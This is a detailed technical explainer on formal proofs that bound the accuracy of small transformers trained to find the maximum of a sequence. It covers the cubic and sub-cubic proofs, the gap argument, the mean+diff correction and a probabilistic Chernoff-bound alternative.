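Dinkelbach's algorithm finds $s^*$ by repeated guessing. With three free positions, the first guess could be −10, the score of the maximum alone. At −10, z does the most harm, and three copies of z score −4.60. With −4.60 as the new guess, y does the most harm, and three copies of y score −4.32. At −4.32, y still does the most harm, so the search ends. Matsui and colleagues proved that for 0-1 problems with whole-number coefficients, the number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of the problem's size and its largest coefficient. But the algorithm does not help the Max-of-K proof, because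 every round has to go through all the tokens in $S$, and one pass is already enough to compute the score of every pure sequence.

### The worst token depends on the number of copies

For a single free position, z was the most harmful of the invented tokens. This changes as more positions become free.

| Free positions, all holding the same token | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.82 | −7.23 | −7.00 |
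| 2 | −9.65 | −5.50 | −5.50 |
| 3 | −9.48 | −4.32 | −4.60 |

One copy of z is worse than one copy of y, two copies of y are as bad as two of z, and three copies of y are worse than three of z. The order changes because the harm per copy depends on the score $s^*$. It is $3(2 - s^*)$ for y and $5(-1 - s^*)$ for z, and the two are equal when $s^*$ is −5.5. Below that score, each copy of z does more harm. But z has a $v$ of −1, so no number of copies can bring the score above −1, while copies of y can bring it close to 2.

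In the formula for cmp, the number of free positions affects only $f$, and the term with $f$ has the sign of $v_x - v_y$. If the fixed part stays the same, the order of two tokens can therefore reverse at most once as free positions are added, and the token with the higher $v$ always ends up as the worse one. Because x gets very little attention, it matches z only at 96 copies and y only at 190.

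These numbers describe sequences that grow longer while the maximum occurs only once. At a fixed length, each added copy of a smaller token replaces a copy of the maximum, so $c$ and $d$ change as well. If the invented sequence has four positions, and the maximum fills every position not taken by the smaller token, then z is the worst token for one or two copies and y is the worst for three.

The averages of the trained models show the same effect among numbers close to the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 50 and occurs once, the wrong answer is 48, and the query token is small enough to ignore. One 49 raises the score to about −16.8, while one 48 raises it only to about −18.3, because the 49 gets more attention. This order holds up to four copies. At five copies, the 48s are slightly worse, at −8.82 against −8.85 for the 49s. A sequence of length 4 cannot contain five copies, but one of length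 10 or 20 can, though a model trained for those lengths would have somewhat different averages. When the numbers are far apart, no realistic sequence is long enough to reverse the order. If the wrong answer is 30, it would take about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> copies before 30 did more harm than 49.

Finding the worst token for one number of copies is therefore not enough to cover the others. A token can also be harmless when it appears a few times but cause an error when it appears more often. Gross and colleagues' program runs a separate test for each number of copies.

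### From scores to correct answers

Theorem 7 is about the score for one wrong answer, but correctness depends on all 63. Say that a token $t'$ passes if the pure sequence with $t'$ in every free position has a negative logit difference for every wrong answer, with the positions' contribution set to its worst value. If $S$ is the set of tokens that pass, the model is correct on every sequence that has the same fixed part and fills the free positions with any mix of tokens from $S$.

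To prove this, take any such sequence and any wrong answer $t^*$. By Theorem 7, there is a token $x$ in $S$ whose pure sequence has a score for $t^*$ at least as high as that of the mixture. The direct path and the worst-case allowance for the positions add the same constants to both scores. The total for the pure sequence is negative because $x$ passed, so the total for the mixture, which is no higher, is also negative. The same reasoning applies to each of the other wrong answers. The token $x$ may be different each time, but every token in $S$ has passed for all the wrong answers.

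Because the theorem holds for any set $S$, the program can test every token below the maximum first and then take $S$ to be the tokens that passed. If 49 of 50 tokens pass and there are two free positions, the 50 tests establish that the answer is right for 49 × 49 = 2,401 of the 2,500 fillings.

The converse does not hold, because a token can fail its pure test even if the model is right on some mixtures that contain it. In the invented example, suppose the direct path and the positions together add 7 to every score, so that a score has to be below −7 to pass. Two copies of x pass at −9.65, while two copies of y or z fail at −5.50, so $S$ contains only x. The mixture of x and y scores −7.11, which is also below the limit, but the proof counts it as wrong because y is not in $S$. This lowers the provable accuracy even when every pure test is exact.

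The main text of the paper gives a more memorable version of the result, in which the model is correct on a given sequence if it is correct on every pure sequence that has the same maximum and query token and contains only tokens from the given sequence. Gross and colleagues add that one-layer transformers without MLPs satisfy "a variant" of this property. The qualification is necessary because positions also contribute to the logits directly, through PVOU, so the property can fail if taken literally.

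Let $w_i$ be the push that position $i$ itself gives towards the wrong answer. The term for a free position in the short proof then becomes

$$e^{b_i}\, u_t\, (v_t + w_i - s^*),$$

and the token that makes it largest may depend on the position. For an example, put the maximum in the last position of a sequence of three, and let the two free positions have $w_1 = +1$ and $w_2 = -1$. Two copies of y still score −5.50, and so do two copies of z. But z followed by y scores −97/18, or about −5.39, which is higher than either. If the direct path adds 5.45, the model is right on both of the pure sequences (and on those with more copies of the maximum, which score lower still) and wrong on the mixture.

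The proof avoids this error by leaving the $w_i$ out of the sequence score and adding the largest of them at the end, in this case +1. Both pure sequences then have a total of 0.95 and fail, so the proof establishes nothing about the mixture. This method is more conservative, but it lets Theorem 7 apply exactly to the score without the $w_i$. The program therefore tests relaxed sequences, whose tokens could occur together but whose positions contribute more than they do in reality.

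Theorem 7 also takes the positions of the maximum as given. If a sequence of length 20 has nine copies of the third token and ten of the maximum before the query token, they can be arranged in 92,378 ways, and each arrangement can have its own values of $c$, $d$ and $f$. But Gross and colleagues prove that checking two of these orders is enough: one puts the copies of the maximum in the positions with the highest $b_i$, the other in those with the lowest.

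## Can the proof avoid trying every non-maximum token?

Gross and colleagues call the proof that uses Theorem 7 the cubic proof, because the number of cases it tests grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It runs a test for every combination of maximum token, query token, third token and number of copies. It then adds up the sequences that the successful tests cover and divides by the number of all sequences, which gives the proven accuracy. With 64 tokens and K = 4, there are 178,816 tests. Without the loop over the third token, 6,301 tests would be enough, and their number would grow with the square of the vocabulary size instead of the cube.

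Using Theorem 7 with only the worst third token for each pair of maximum and query doesn't avoid the loop, because finding that token means going through all the candidates. Ranking the tokens once in advance doesn't work either, because the harm a token does depends on both the query token, which affects its attention score, and the maximum, which affects how strongly it pushes towards a wrong answer. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the same work, says a cruder method is used because the exact combined score takes too much computation.

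Tables indexed by two tokens are still small enough to compute, so in their sub-cubic proofs, Gross and colleagues examine each path through the model separately and group its inputs by two of the three kinds of token.

### A minimum distance from the maximum

The trained models attend more to larger tokens, so only tokens just below the maximum can draw much attention away from it. Let $m$ be the maximum, and suppose every other token, including the query token if it is not the maximum, is smaller by at least $g$. Gross and colleagues call $g$ the gap. If the maximum is 50 and the gap is 3, the other tokens all lie between 0 and 47.

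Let $A$ be the highest attention score that the query token gives to any token from 0 to $m - g$, and let $c$ be the number of positions that do not hold the maximum. If we replace the scores of the tokens in those positions by $A$, none of them falls, so the maximum cannot gain attention. Leaving position scores aside, the copies of the maximum together get at least

$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = \frac{(K-c)\,e^{a_m}}{(K-c)\,e^{a_m} + c\,e^{A}}.$$

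(With position scores, the program also puts the copies of the maximum in the positions with the lowest scores, the worst order when there are only two kinds of token.)

The table is for sequences of length 4 in which the maximum occurs once and the other three tokens are all $g$ below it. It uses the trained models' average slope of 1.236 per token step, which is a factor of 3.44 in attention weight.

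| Gap g | Weight of the maximum relative to one other token | Attention on the maximum | Share of all sequences with no token inside the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 53% | 100% |
| 2 | 11.8 | 80% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 40.8 | 93% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 140 | 98% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 483 | 99.4% | 77.2% |

A wider gap protects the maximum better but covers fewer sequences.

The attention figures in the table assume that the score is exactly linear in the token, whereas the proof uses the model's actual scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the score rises by 1.22 per step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the rise were one standard deviation below average, attention on the maximum for a gap of 3 would fall from 93 to 90 percent. Position scores of average size, 0.31, would reduce it from 93 to 88 percent if they lowered the maximum's score and raised all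 the others.

### The test for a whole group

The tokens from 0 to $m - g$ share at most $1 - \alpha_{\text{low}}$ of the attention. The program also needs to limit how far this attention can shift the output towards a wrong answer, and it uses one limit for the whole group. When the model attends to a token $t$, the shift is the difference between two entries in row $t$ of EVOU. This is at most the difference between the row's highest and lowest entries, which depends on neither the maximum nor the wrong answer. The program uses the largest such difference in the group as the worst output effect $V$.

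Write $V_m$ for the push from attending to the maximum itself, under whichever wrong answer makes it worst. In a model that copies well, $V_m$ is negative. The group passes if

$$\alpha_{\text{low}}\, V_m + (1 - \alpha_{\text{low}})\, V + D + W < 0,$$

where $D$ is the most that the direct path can add for this query token and $W$ is the most that the positions can add. If $V_m$ is larger than $V$, attention to the maximum is the greater danger, and the program uses an upper limit on that attention instead.

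This takes only quadratic time because the group always begins at token 0. For each query token, the program goes through the 64 attention scores once, from token 0 upwards, and records the highest score so far. These running maxima give $A$ for every maximum and every gap. A single pass over the rows of EVOU gives $V$ in the same way. Each test then takes a few lookups and a softmax over K positions.

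Measured values show roughly how large a gap the test needs. In the model examined closely, $V_m$ is at most about −7 in 96 percent of cases, and the difference between the highest and lowest entries of an EVOU row averages 43. With $V_m = -7$, $V = 43$ and the attention figures from the table, the first two terms of the test add up to +16.3 for a gap of 1, +3.1 for 2, −3.6 for 3 and −6.0 for 4. A single neighbour of the maximum can therefore make the test fail, but tokens three or four steps away have little effect. Gross and colleagues similarly estimate that one other token's effect, relative to the maximum's attention, is about 13 at a gap of 1, 1.1 at 3 and 0.3 at 4.

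The direct path's entries have an average size of about 2.5, and the highest and lowest of 64 such numbers could easily differ by more than 7. No gap would then be wide enough, because even full attention to the maximum contributes only −7. The mean+diff correction, explained below, repairs this loss, among others.

### What softmax supplies and what training has to supply

With softmax, a position gains attention weight when its score rises, and the result is a weighted average. The test's validity depends only on these two facts, which hold for any model parameters. Larger tokens have higher scores only because the models learned this in training, and another model could have learned the opposite.

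If scores decreased as token size increased, token 0 would have the highest score, and the running maximum would equal that score for every group. Then $\alpha_{\text{low}}$ would be close to zero and nearly every test would fail, leaving a bound near zero.

Even one irregular token can greatly weaken the gap argument's guarantee. Suppose the maximum is 50, and some query token gives the number 7 the attention score that 49 should have. The running maximum includes that score from token 7 upwards. The attention guaranteed to the 50 therefore stays at 53 percent for every gap up to 43, and a gap of 44 leaves only the tokens 0 to 6. The cubic proof could drop just the 7 from its set of permitted tokens. The gap argument therefore relies much more on orderly attention than Theorem 7 does. Topos Institute's slides also note that which tokens are bad to attend to in these models is largely independent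 of the maximum, which makes a common treatment of the output effects more reasonable.

The size of the lead matters as well as its direction. In *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no attention weight among $n$ items can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. With $\delta$ fixed, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as items are added. They also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and found that its attention spread out on larger sets. They then bound $\delta$ using the lengths of the input vectors and the largest singular values of the query and key matrices (roughly, the most each matrix can stretch a vector), so for inputs of a given size, sharp attention requires large weights in these matrices, which only training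 can provide.

For the same reason, a fixed gap gives the maximum a smaller share of the attention in a longer sequence. At K = 20, with nineteen other tokens at distance 3 and the same average slope, the maximum gets 68 percent of the attention instead of 93. A gap of 5 raises this to 96 percent, but only a little over a quarter of all sequences of length 20 have no token inside a gap that wide. The Max-of-K models use the ordinary softmax, but *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a modified softmax that multiplies all scores by $s \log N$, where $s$ is a constant and $N$ is the number of items, so the lead of the highest score grows with the length of the input. An item whose score leads another's by $\delta$ before this scaling then gets $N^{s\delta}$ times as much attention. If $s\delta$ is greater than 1, that factor grows faster than the number of competitors.

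### Where g comes from

The program receives the gaps as input, in a table with one entry for each combination of maximum token, query token and number of non-maximum tokens. It checks each entry with the test above. If the test passes, the program counts every sequence in the group as correct, and otherwise it counts none of them. Gross and colleagues state the theorem for every possible table, so a badly chosen gap can lower the bound but can't make it false.

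They fill the table by a separate search. Ideally, each entry would be the smallest gap for which the model answers correctly on all sequences whose other tokens are at least that far below the maximum. The simplest way to find it takes longer than the brute-force proof. Proof length covers only storing and checking the table, so it excludes this search, but for a single small model the simple search saves no work overall. Gross and colleagues expect the search to be very easy to speed up. For example, one could run the quick test itself at gaps of 1, 2, 3 and so on until it passes, which takes at most 63 attempts for each combination.

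For the closely examined model, most gaps are between 1 and 5. Relying on them leaves out about 6.9 percent of all sequences, close to the 6.1 percent that a gap of 2 everywhere would leave out.

A sequence with a token inside the gap counts as wrong, regardless of the model's output. With a maximum of 50 and a gap of 3, the program can count 50, 47, 10, 3 as correct but not 50, 48, 10, 3. The query token must also be outside the gap, unless it equals the maximum. If the query token is 48, the program skips every sequence with that maximum and query token, even if the other tokens are all very small.

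The published pseudocode slightly undercounts the permitted tokens. With a maximum of 50 and a gap of 3, there are 48 of them, 0 to 47, but the program multiplies by 47 for each free position. (The paper sometimes describes the permitted tokens as "at most" $m - g$ and sometimes as "less than" it.) With two free positions, the undercount leaves out about 4 percent of the sequences in a group that has passed. The bound stays valid because undercounting correct sequences can only lower it.

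Gross and colleagues also sketch a way to recover some of the sequences they leave out, but they did not implement it. One table would store the worst output effect for each pair of a maximum and a smaller token, with separate entries for tokens inside and outside the gap. A second would store the smallest increase in attention from each token to the next. Both would take quadratic time to build. The proof could then treat tokens close to the maximum as harmless if their own output effect is small enough.

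### One token's value with another's attention

The limit on attention and the limit on output effect come from separate searches through the same group, which can end at different tokens. When they do, the test combines the attention of one token with the output effect of another. Theorem 15 shows that this is valid in general. For a sequence of two kinds of token, it keeps their values unchanged but gives one kind the attention score of whichever permitted token makes the result most extreme. The resulting relaxed score is a valid limit on the real one.

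The paper gives only a sketch of a proof, and the notation is confusing, because $t_{\max}$ in this theorem means the token with the larger $v$, which is usually not the maximum of the sequence. The version that the test needs follows from facts already proved. If the maximum token has value $v_m$ and total attention $\alpha$, and no other token has a value above $V$, then

$$s \;\le\; \alpha\, v_m + (1 - \alpha)\, V,$$

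because the others share $1 - \alpha$ of a weighted average. When $v_m$ is below $V$, the right side grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, and monotonicity gives the smallest possible $\alpha$. The argument doesn't need Theorem 7 at all.

The invented tokens x, y and z show the downside of this relaxation. Let them be the three numbers just below the maximum, in increasing order. Their exponentiated scores are 0.1, 3 and 5, and the maximum's is 10, so attention increases with token size, as the gap argument requires. The relaxed token is the hypothetical one from the earlier example, with the value of x (8) and the attention of z.

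| Number of free positions | Worst real filling | Relaxed token in every free position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | −5.50 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −4.32 | +0.80 |

If the direct path and the positions add nothing to the score, none of the 27 ways to fill the three free positions scores above −4.32, so the model is right on all of them. The cubic proof establishes this by testing x, y and z one at a time. The sub-cubic test with a gap of 1 gets +0.80, so it has to count all 27 as wrong.

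A wider gap recovers some of them. With a gap of 2, the permitted tokens are x and y, and the relaxed token has the value of x and the attention of y. Three copies of it score (−100 + 72)/19 = −1.47, so the test passes and proves the model correct on 8 of the 27 fillings. With a gap of 3, only x remains, and the program can count only one filling. A gap of 2 is therefore best, but it still leaves 19 fillings unproven, even though the model makes no mistake on them.

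The program makes three more relaxations of this kind. First, it does not treat a query token below the maximum separately as an attended token, so the relaxed sequence contains only copies of the maximum and of the relaxed token, and may not include the actual query token. Second, the output effect $V$ assumes that the attended token adds least to the right answer. In the trained models, a token adds 21.7 more to its own number than to another on average, about half of the 43 that the program allows in a typical row. Third, the terms of the test may refer to different wrong answers. The direct path might add most to the answer 12 and the attended tokens to the answer 30, but a real error requires a single wrong answer to beat the right one on the total.

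The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, regards this as the basic problem with provable guarantees for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network could interact, even incidentally, and that each worst-case allowance loosens the bound. In the Max-of-K model, the interactions can be worked out by computing the exact combinations, but the sub-cubic proof doesn't do this because it would take too much computation.

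### The mean+diff correction

Some of this loss is cheap to avoid. Let $f(q,t)$ be the amount that the direct path adds to the wrong answer $t$ when the query token is $q$, and let $h(t,m)$ be the amount added by attention when the maximum is $m$. (The direct path also contributes to the right answer, and the same treatment works there.) For each pair of query and maximum, the program has to know whether

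$$\max_t \left[ f(q,t) + h(t,m) \right]$$

is negative. Computing this exactly means going through every $t$ for every pair, which takes cubic time. The simple way out is to take the largest $f$ and the largest $h$ separately, but they may belong to different answers.

Suppose that $f$ varies a good deal with the answer but only slightly with the query token. Then most of $f$ is captured by its average over query tokens, $\bar f(t)$, which no longer depends on $q$. We can move this average into the part with $h$, where the program still keeps track of $t$, and replace only the remainder with its worst value:

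$$\max_t \left[ f(q,t) + h(t,m) \right] \;\le\; \max_t \left[ \bar f(t) + h(t,m) \right] + \max_t \left[ f(q,t) - \bar f(t) \right].$$

This holds because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The first term on the right depends only on $m$ and the second only on $q$, so tabulating each takes quadratic time, as does adding them for every pair $(m, q)$.

Suppose there are two wrong answers, 12 and 30, and two query tokens. The first query token adds 5 to the answer 12 and −5 to the answer 30. The second adds 4 and −2. The averages over the two query tokens are 4.5 for 12 and −3.5 for 30. After subtracting these averages, the largest remainder is 0.5 for the first query token and 1.5 for the second. Attention adds −9 to the answer 12 and −3 to the answer 30 with one maximum token, and −10 and −2 with another.

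| Query token | Maximum | Exact worst case | Separate maxima | With mean+diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | −4 | +2 | −4 |
| first | second | −5 | +3 | −5 |
| second | first | −5 | +1 | −3 |
| second | second | −4 | +2 | −4 |

The model is right in all four cases. Using separate maxima fails in all four, because it combines the direct path's boost to the answer 12 with attention's weaker suppression of the answer 30. With the correction, all four cases pass, and three give the exact value.

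If every remainder lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the corrected value exceeds the exact one by at most $2\varepsilon$. The excess from separate maxima has no such limit. However, the corrected value can be higher than the one from separate maxima when $f$ varies strongly with the query token. Suppose the first query token adds 0 to both answers, the second adds −10 to the answer 12 and 0 to the answer 30, and attention adds −3 to each. For the first query token, separate maxima give the exact value of −3. The average for the answer 12 is −5, so the remainder is +5 and the corrected value is +2. Both methods give valid upper bounds, so one could compute both and use the lower.

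Gross and colleagues state the inequality for the maximum over all three variables at once. In that form the correction would be unnecessary, because adding the largest $f$ and the largest $h$ for each $t$ gives the exact answer in the same time. The correction is useful because the program needs a separate answer for each pair of query and maximum.

They apply it to the direct path and to the attention on the maximum, both of which vary little with the query token. They later checked this for the direct path and found that replacing each row of EU with the average row hardly changes the bound. Across the 151 models, the correction raises the average proven accuracy from about 35 to about 70 percent. Any function of $t$ can replace the average in the inequality. Folding the average position vector into the token embeddings uses the same idea.

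Their pseudocode for the version with the correction reverses one condition. When attention to other tokens is the greater danger, it selects the upper limit on the maximum's attention instead of the lower one. Following it literally would make the bound invalid. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts both the simpler listing and the argument for the test.

The running time of the whole sub-cubic program grows in proportion to $v^2K^2 + v^2d$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The first term comes from computing a softmax over K positions for each of about $v^2K$ relaxed cases. The second comes from multiplying out the 64 × 64 tables. A low-rank approximation of EQKE, which does not involve softmax, can avoid part of this multiplication.

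## How much proof length is saved, and how much accuracy is lost?

Gross and colleagues ran the proofs on the 151 models for K = 4 and on 604 further models, 151 for each of four other settings: sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers with the same vocabulary, and sequences of 10 numbers with a vocabulary of 128. They ran the models on every sequence only at K = 4. For longer sequences they estimated the true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some sequences more often than others and corrects for this with weights. The brute-force operation counts in those rows are estimates of what a full run would take.

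| K | Vocabulary | True accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Sub-cubic without mean+diff | Operations: brute force, cubic, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2<sup>47</sup>, 2<sup>25</sup>, 2<sup>21</sup> |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 ± 0.0018 | 0.941 ± 0.011 | 0.705 ± 0.031 | 0.405 ± 0.073 | 2<sup>54</sup>, 2<sup>26</sup>, 2<sup>22</sup> |
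| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 ± 0.0013 | 0.914 ± 0.021 | 0.674 ± 0.028 | 0.539 ± 0.061 | 2<sup>86</sup>, 2<sup>28</sup>, 2<sup>23</sup> |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 ± 0.0031 | 0.882 ± 0.012 | 0.622 ± 0.031 | 0.390 ± 0.070 | 2<sup>96</sup>, 2<sup>31</sup>, 2<sup>24</sup> |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 ± 0.015 | 0.884 ± 0.040 | 0.561 ± 0.043 | 0.486 ± 0.060 | 2<sup>148</sup>, 2<sup>29</sup>, 2<sup>24</sup> |

Each accuracy is a mean over 151 models with its standard deviation, and the operation counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

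At K = 4, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is 4.6 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and proves an accuracy 25 points lower than the cubic proof does. An average model gets about 13,400 sequences wrong, while the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 unproven and the sub-cubic proof about 5 million.

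These counts may overstate the saving at K = 4. Dividing 2<sup>47</sup> by the number of sequences gives 2<sup>23</sup>, or about 8 million, operations per sequence, but multiplying the vectors at four positions by all of the model's matrices should take only about 70,000. Gross and colleagues call their count approximate and don't discuss the difference. With the smaller figure, the cubic proof is about 30,000 times shorter than brute force. Even then, brute force limited to as many operations as the cubic proof would check only about 500 sequences and prove an accuracy of 0.003 percent. At K = 20, where the cubic proof finishes in under two minutes, the discrepancy hardly matters because the saving is more than 2<sup>100</sup> on either count.

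### Why the second step costs so much more

Gross and colleagues measure how much of a model a proof treats as a black box by counting the numbers that must be looked up because the proof doesn't explain them. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Brute force treats the whole model as one table with 64 logits for each of the 16,777,216 sequences, or 2<sup>30</sup> numbers. The cubic proof looks up only the entries of the five matrices, which total 12,800 numbers at K = 4, or roughly 2<sup>14</sup>. The sub-cubic proof has an unexplained dimensionality of 2<sup>13</sup>.

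The step from brute force to the cubic proof therefore removes almost all of the redundancy. It loses little accuracy, because splitting the model into five matrices is exact and Theorem 7 gives the exact worst case of the sequence score. After that, a proof can save more work only by discarding information that affects the answer, such as which output effect belongs to which attention score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a tension between the tightness of a bound and the compactness of its proof, and here that tension appears mostly after the cubic proof.

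The small vocabulary also limits the savings from the second step. The sub-cubic proof avoids a loop over 64 tokens but still must multiply out the 64 × 64 tables. With a vocabulary of 128 and K = 10, the sub-cubic proof takes about 128 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, with a similar accuracy loss of 26 points.

Some variants avoid part of the multiplication by using low-rank approximations of the tables. At K = 4, approximating EQKE gives a bound of 0.675, approximating EU gives 0.633, and approximating both gives 0.610. None of them needs fewer operations than the plain sub-cubic proof at this size, because checking the approximation takes about as many operations as it saves. If the proof bounds the errors of the separate attention matrices without multiplying the matrices together, the errors accumulate and the bound falls to 0.316.

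One variant of the EU approximation, which relies on singular values alone, has an accuracy bound of 3.38 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Exactly 57 sequences repeat a single number from 7 to 63, and these are presumably the ones on which it proves the models correct, since the models copy numbers below 7 unreliably.

The tightness of a bound depends on more than the length of the proof. Gross and colleagues compared the bounds that different models got from proofs of the same length, all of which treat EQKE as a rank-one matrix (one whose rows are all multiples of a single row). The closer a model's EQKE was to rank one, the tighter its bound tended to be. In the class of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness at K = 4 and 22 percent at K = 20. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder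 Features* (2026), later proofs for models trained on modular addition and other group operations also reached better bounds when they used more detailed explanations. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from gaps in people's understanding of a model, and a better explanation could recover it without a longer proof.

### Why the cubic bound weakens with length

The cubic bound falls from 0.953 at K = 4 to 0.884 at K = 20, while the true accuracy hardly changes. A likely reason is that, for each number of copies, the program counts the tokens that pass their pure test and raises that count to the power of the number of copies. A single failure therefore removes every sequence that contains the token.

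Suppose the maximum is 60 and occurs once, the query token is smaller, and of the 60 smaller tokens only 59 fails the test. At K = 4, two positions are free, and the proof counts (59/60)<sup>2</sup>, or 97 percent, of the ways to fill them. At K = 20, eighteen are free, and it counts (59/60)<sup>18</sup>, or 74 percent. The test at K = 20 fills all eighteen free positions with 59, but 86 percent of the sequences that the proof rejects contain 59 in only one of them, and a single 59 takes far less attention from the maximum.

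We should also expect models to fail when a sequence has many copies of a number just below the maximum. At the average slope for K = 4, the maximum gets 3.44 times the weight of the number just below it, so four copies of that number outweigh the maximum. Models trained on longer sequences must separate neighbouring numbers more sharply than this, because otherwise the cubic bound at K = 20 would be well below 0.884.

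Near ties are common enough to account for the whole loss when the vocabulary is 64. At K = 4, about 6.1 percent of sequences contain the number just below their maximum, and the cubic proof leaves 4.7 percent of sequences unproven. At K = 20, 27 percent contain that number and 11.6 percent are unproven. With a vocabulary of 128 and K = 10, however, only 7.5 percent contain it, while 11.8 percent are unproven. Some of these failures must have another cause, most likely numbers two or more below the maximum. The larger vocabulary gives the model twice as many numbers to fit, which probably makes neighbours harder to separate.

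### Where the lost accuracy goes

Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof but only one cubic proof. The cubic proof loses accuracy for at least three reasons, and no experiment in the paper measures their effects separately.

The program loses some accuracy in its treatment of positions. It assumes the worst order of the tokens and adds the largest contribution that any position could make to the output. Gross and colleagues didn't refine the output part because it is small. The order can matter more in a near tie. One example is a sequence with one 50, two 49s and a small query token. With the trained models' averages and no position scores, the sequence score for the answer 49 is −5.75. If the position scores lower the attention score of the 50 by 0.31, their average size, and raise those of the 49s by the same amount, the sequence score rises to +0.84. The program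 then counts all three arrangements of the 50 and the 49s as wrong, though the model might get two of them right.

Another source is the treatment of wrong answers, where the published pseudocode is stricter than Theorem 7 requires. When a sequence contains a third token, the program doesn't go through the wrong answers one at a time. It takes the worst answer for the direct path, the worst answer for each attended token, and adds up the results, even if they belong to different answers. In the same example, attending to a 49 does most for the answer 49, adding 21.7. Attending to the 50 might do least harm to some other answer, say 30, leaving it 7 below the right one. (In the closely examined model, −7 is the weak end of the typical range.) The combined score is

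$$\frac{3.44 \cdot (-7) + 2 \cdot 21.7}{3.44 + 2} \approx +3.55,$$

so the test fails, although neither 49 nor 30 comes close to beating 50.

Gross and colleagues separate the answers to keep the running time cubic, and they report no version that checks each wrong answer exactly. Such a check would multiply the work by at most 64, to about 2<sup>31</sup> operations at K = 4. That is still 2<sup>16</sup> times fewer than their count for brute force, and the check would probably recover part of the 4.6 points.

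The third source is the rejection of mixed sequences that contain a failed token, even when the model is right on them. It depends on the other two, because whenever a token fails unnecessarily, the mixed sequences containing it are also rejected.

In the examined model, the sub-cubic proof leaves out 6.9 percent of sequences because it relies on gaps. Removing the mean+diff correction lowers the proof's average bound by 35 points at K = 4 but by only 7.5 points at K = 20. In the variant with a low-rank EQKE, removing the correction from the final attention step alone lowers the bound by about 19 percent. Nobody has measured how much accuracy is lost by pairing one token's output effect with another's attention. Subtracting the 6.9 percent from the total loss doesn't give this loss, because the examined model is better than average, with a bound of 0.784 against an average of 0.661 when the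 low-rank EQKE is used.

The undercount in the published pseudocode, which leaves out one permitted token for every free position, could be a larger source of loss than it first appears. Suppose every test passes with a gap of 1, so that the proof should count every sequence. Adding up the program's counts over all maximum and query tokens gives a share of only

$$\left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{K-1},$$

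which is 95 percent at K = 4, 94 at K = 5, 87 at K = 10 and 74 at K = 20. Wider gaps lose nearly the same proportion. If the code that produced the results counts in this way, dividing the reported sub-cubic bounds by these shares gives about 0.74, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.76. The decline of the sub-cubic bound with length would then be entirely a matter of counting. The paper alone doesn't settle whether the code shares the error, but changing one line of the program would show how much accuracy it costs.

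### Is the worst case the right target?

All of these losses come from worst-case assumptions. One objection is that a trained model has no reason to do well in the worst case. It learns from random sequences, so it can rely on properties that nearly all of them have. A sequence of one 63 and many 62s can make a Max-of-K model fail, but such sequences rarely occur in training. The cubic proof still tests a token with up to K − 1 copies and rejects it everywhere if it fails.

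One of the paper's coauthors has proposed a probabilistic alternative for the same task. It starts with a condition that guarantees a correct answer. The sequences that meet this condition form a typical set, and the argument then bounds the probability that a random sequence falls outside it.

Fix the maximum, the query token and a wrong answer $t^*$. Let $D$ be the direct path's contribution to $t^*$ and $W$ the most that the positions can add. Multiplying the logit difference by the softmax denominator, which is positive, doesn't change its sign. The model can therefore prefer $t^*$ to the right answer only if

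$$X = \sum_i e^{b_i} g(t_i) \ge 0, \qquad g(t) = u_t\,(v_t + D + W).$$

As in the short proof of Theorem 7, each position now has a term of its own. The number $e^{\lambda X}$ is never negative, and for any $\lambda > 0$ it is at least 1 whenever $X \ge 0$. The probability that $X \ge 0$ is therefore at most the average of $e^{\lambda X}$. If the tokens are independent, this average is a product with one factor per position:

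$$\Pr[X \ge 0] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right] = \prod_i \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda e^{b_i} g(t_i)}\right].$$

This is a Chernoff bound, a standard way to show that a sum of independent quantities rarely goes far from its average. Fixing the maximum makes the tokens slightly dependent, so the argument treats each choice of positions for the maximum separately. It then adds the bounds for the 63 wrong answers. The inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, so one can search numerically for a good value without including the search in the proof.

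The proposal gives this derivation but no measured bounds for trained models, so there is no figure to compare with 0.914 or 0.884. A calculation with the average values from K = 4 shows the kind of difference to expect. It uses a sequence of length 10 that ends in 50, where the other nine numbers are random and smaller. It ignores the direct path and the positions, and assumes that tokens other than 49 and 50 have no effect on the answer 49. Under these assumptions, the model errs only if 49 occurs at least four times.

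| Method | Share of these sequences that it proves correct |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 99.998% |
| Chernoff bound | 99.95% |
| Cubic proof, which drops 49 after testing nine copies | 83% |

The example favours the Chernoff bound, because a real model has many small terms that the bound must also cover, and models trained at K = 10 probably have steeper attention scores. But the reason for the difference also applies to real models. The Chernoff bound accounts for how rarely 49 occurs four times, whereas the cubic proof checks only whether 49 is safe in every free position at once. The Chernoff bound's advantage grows with sequence length, and for short sequences it is easier to list the failures directly.

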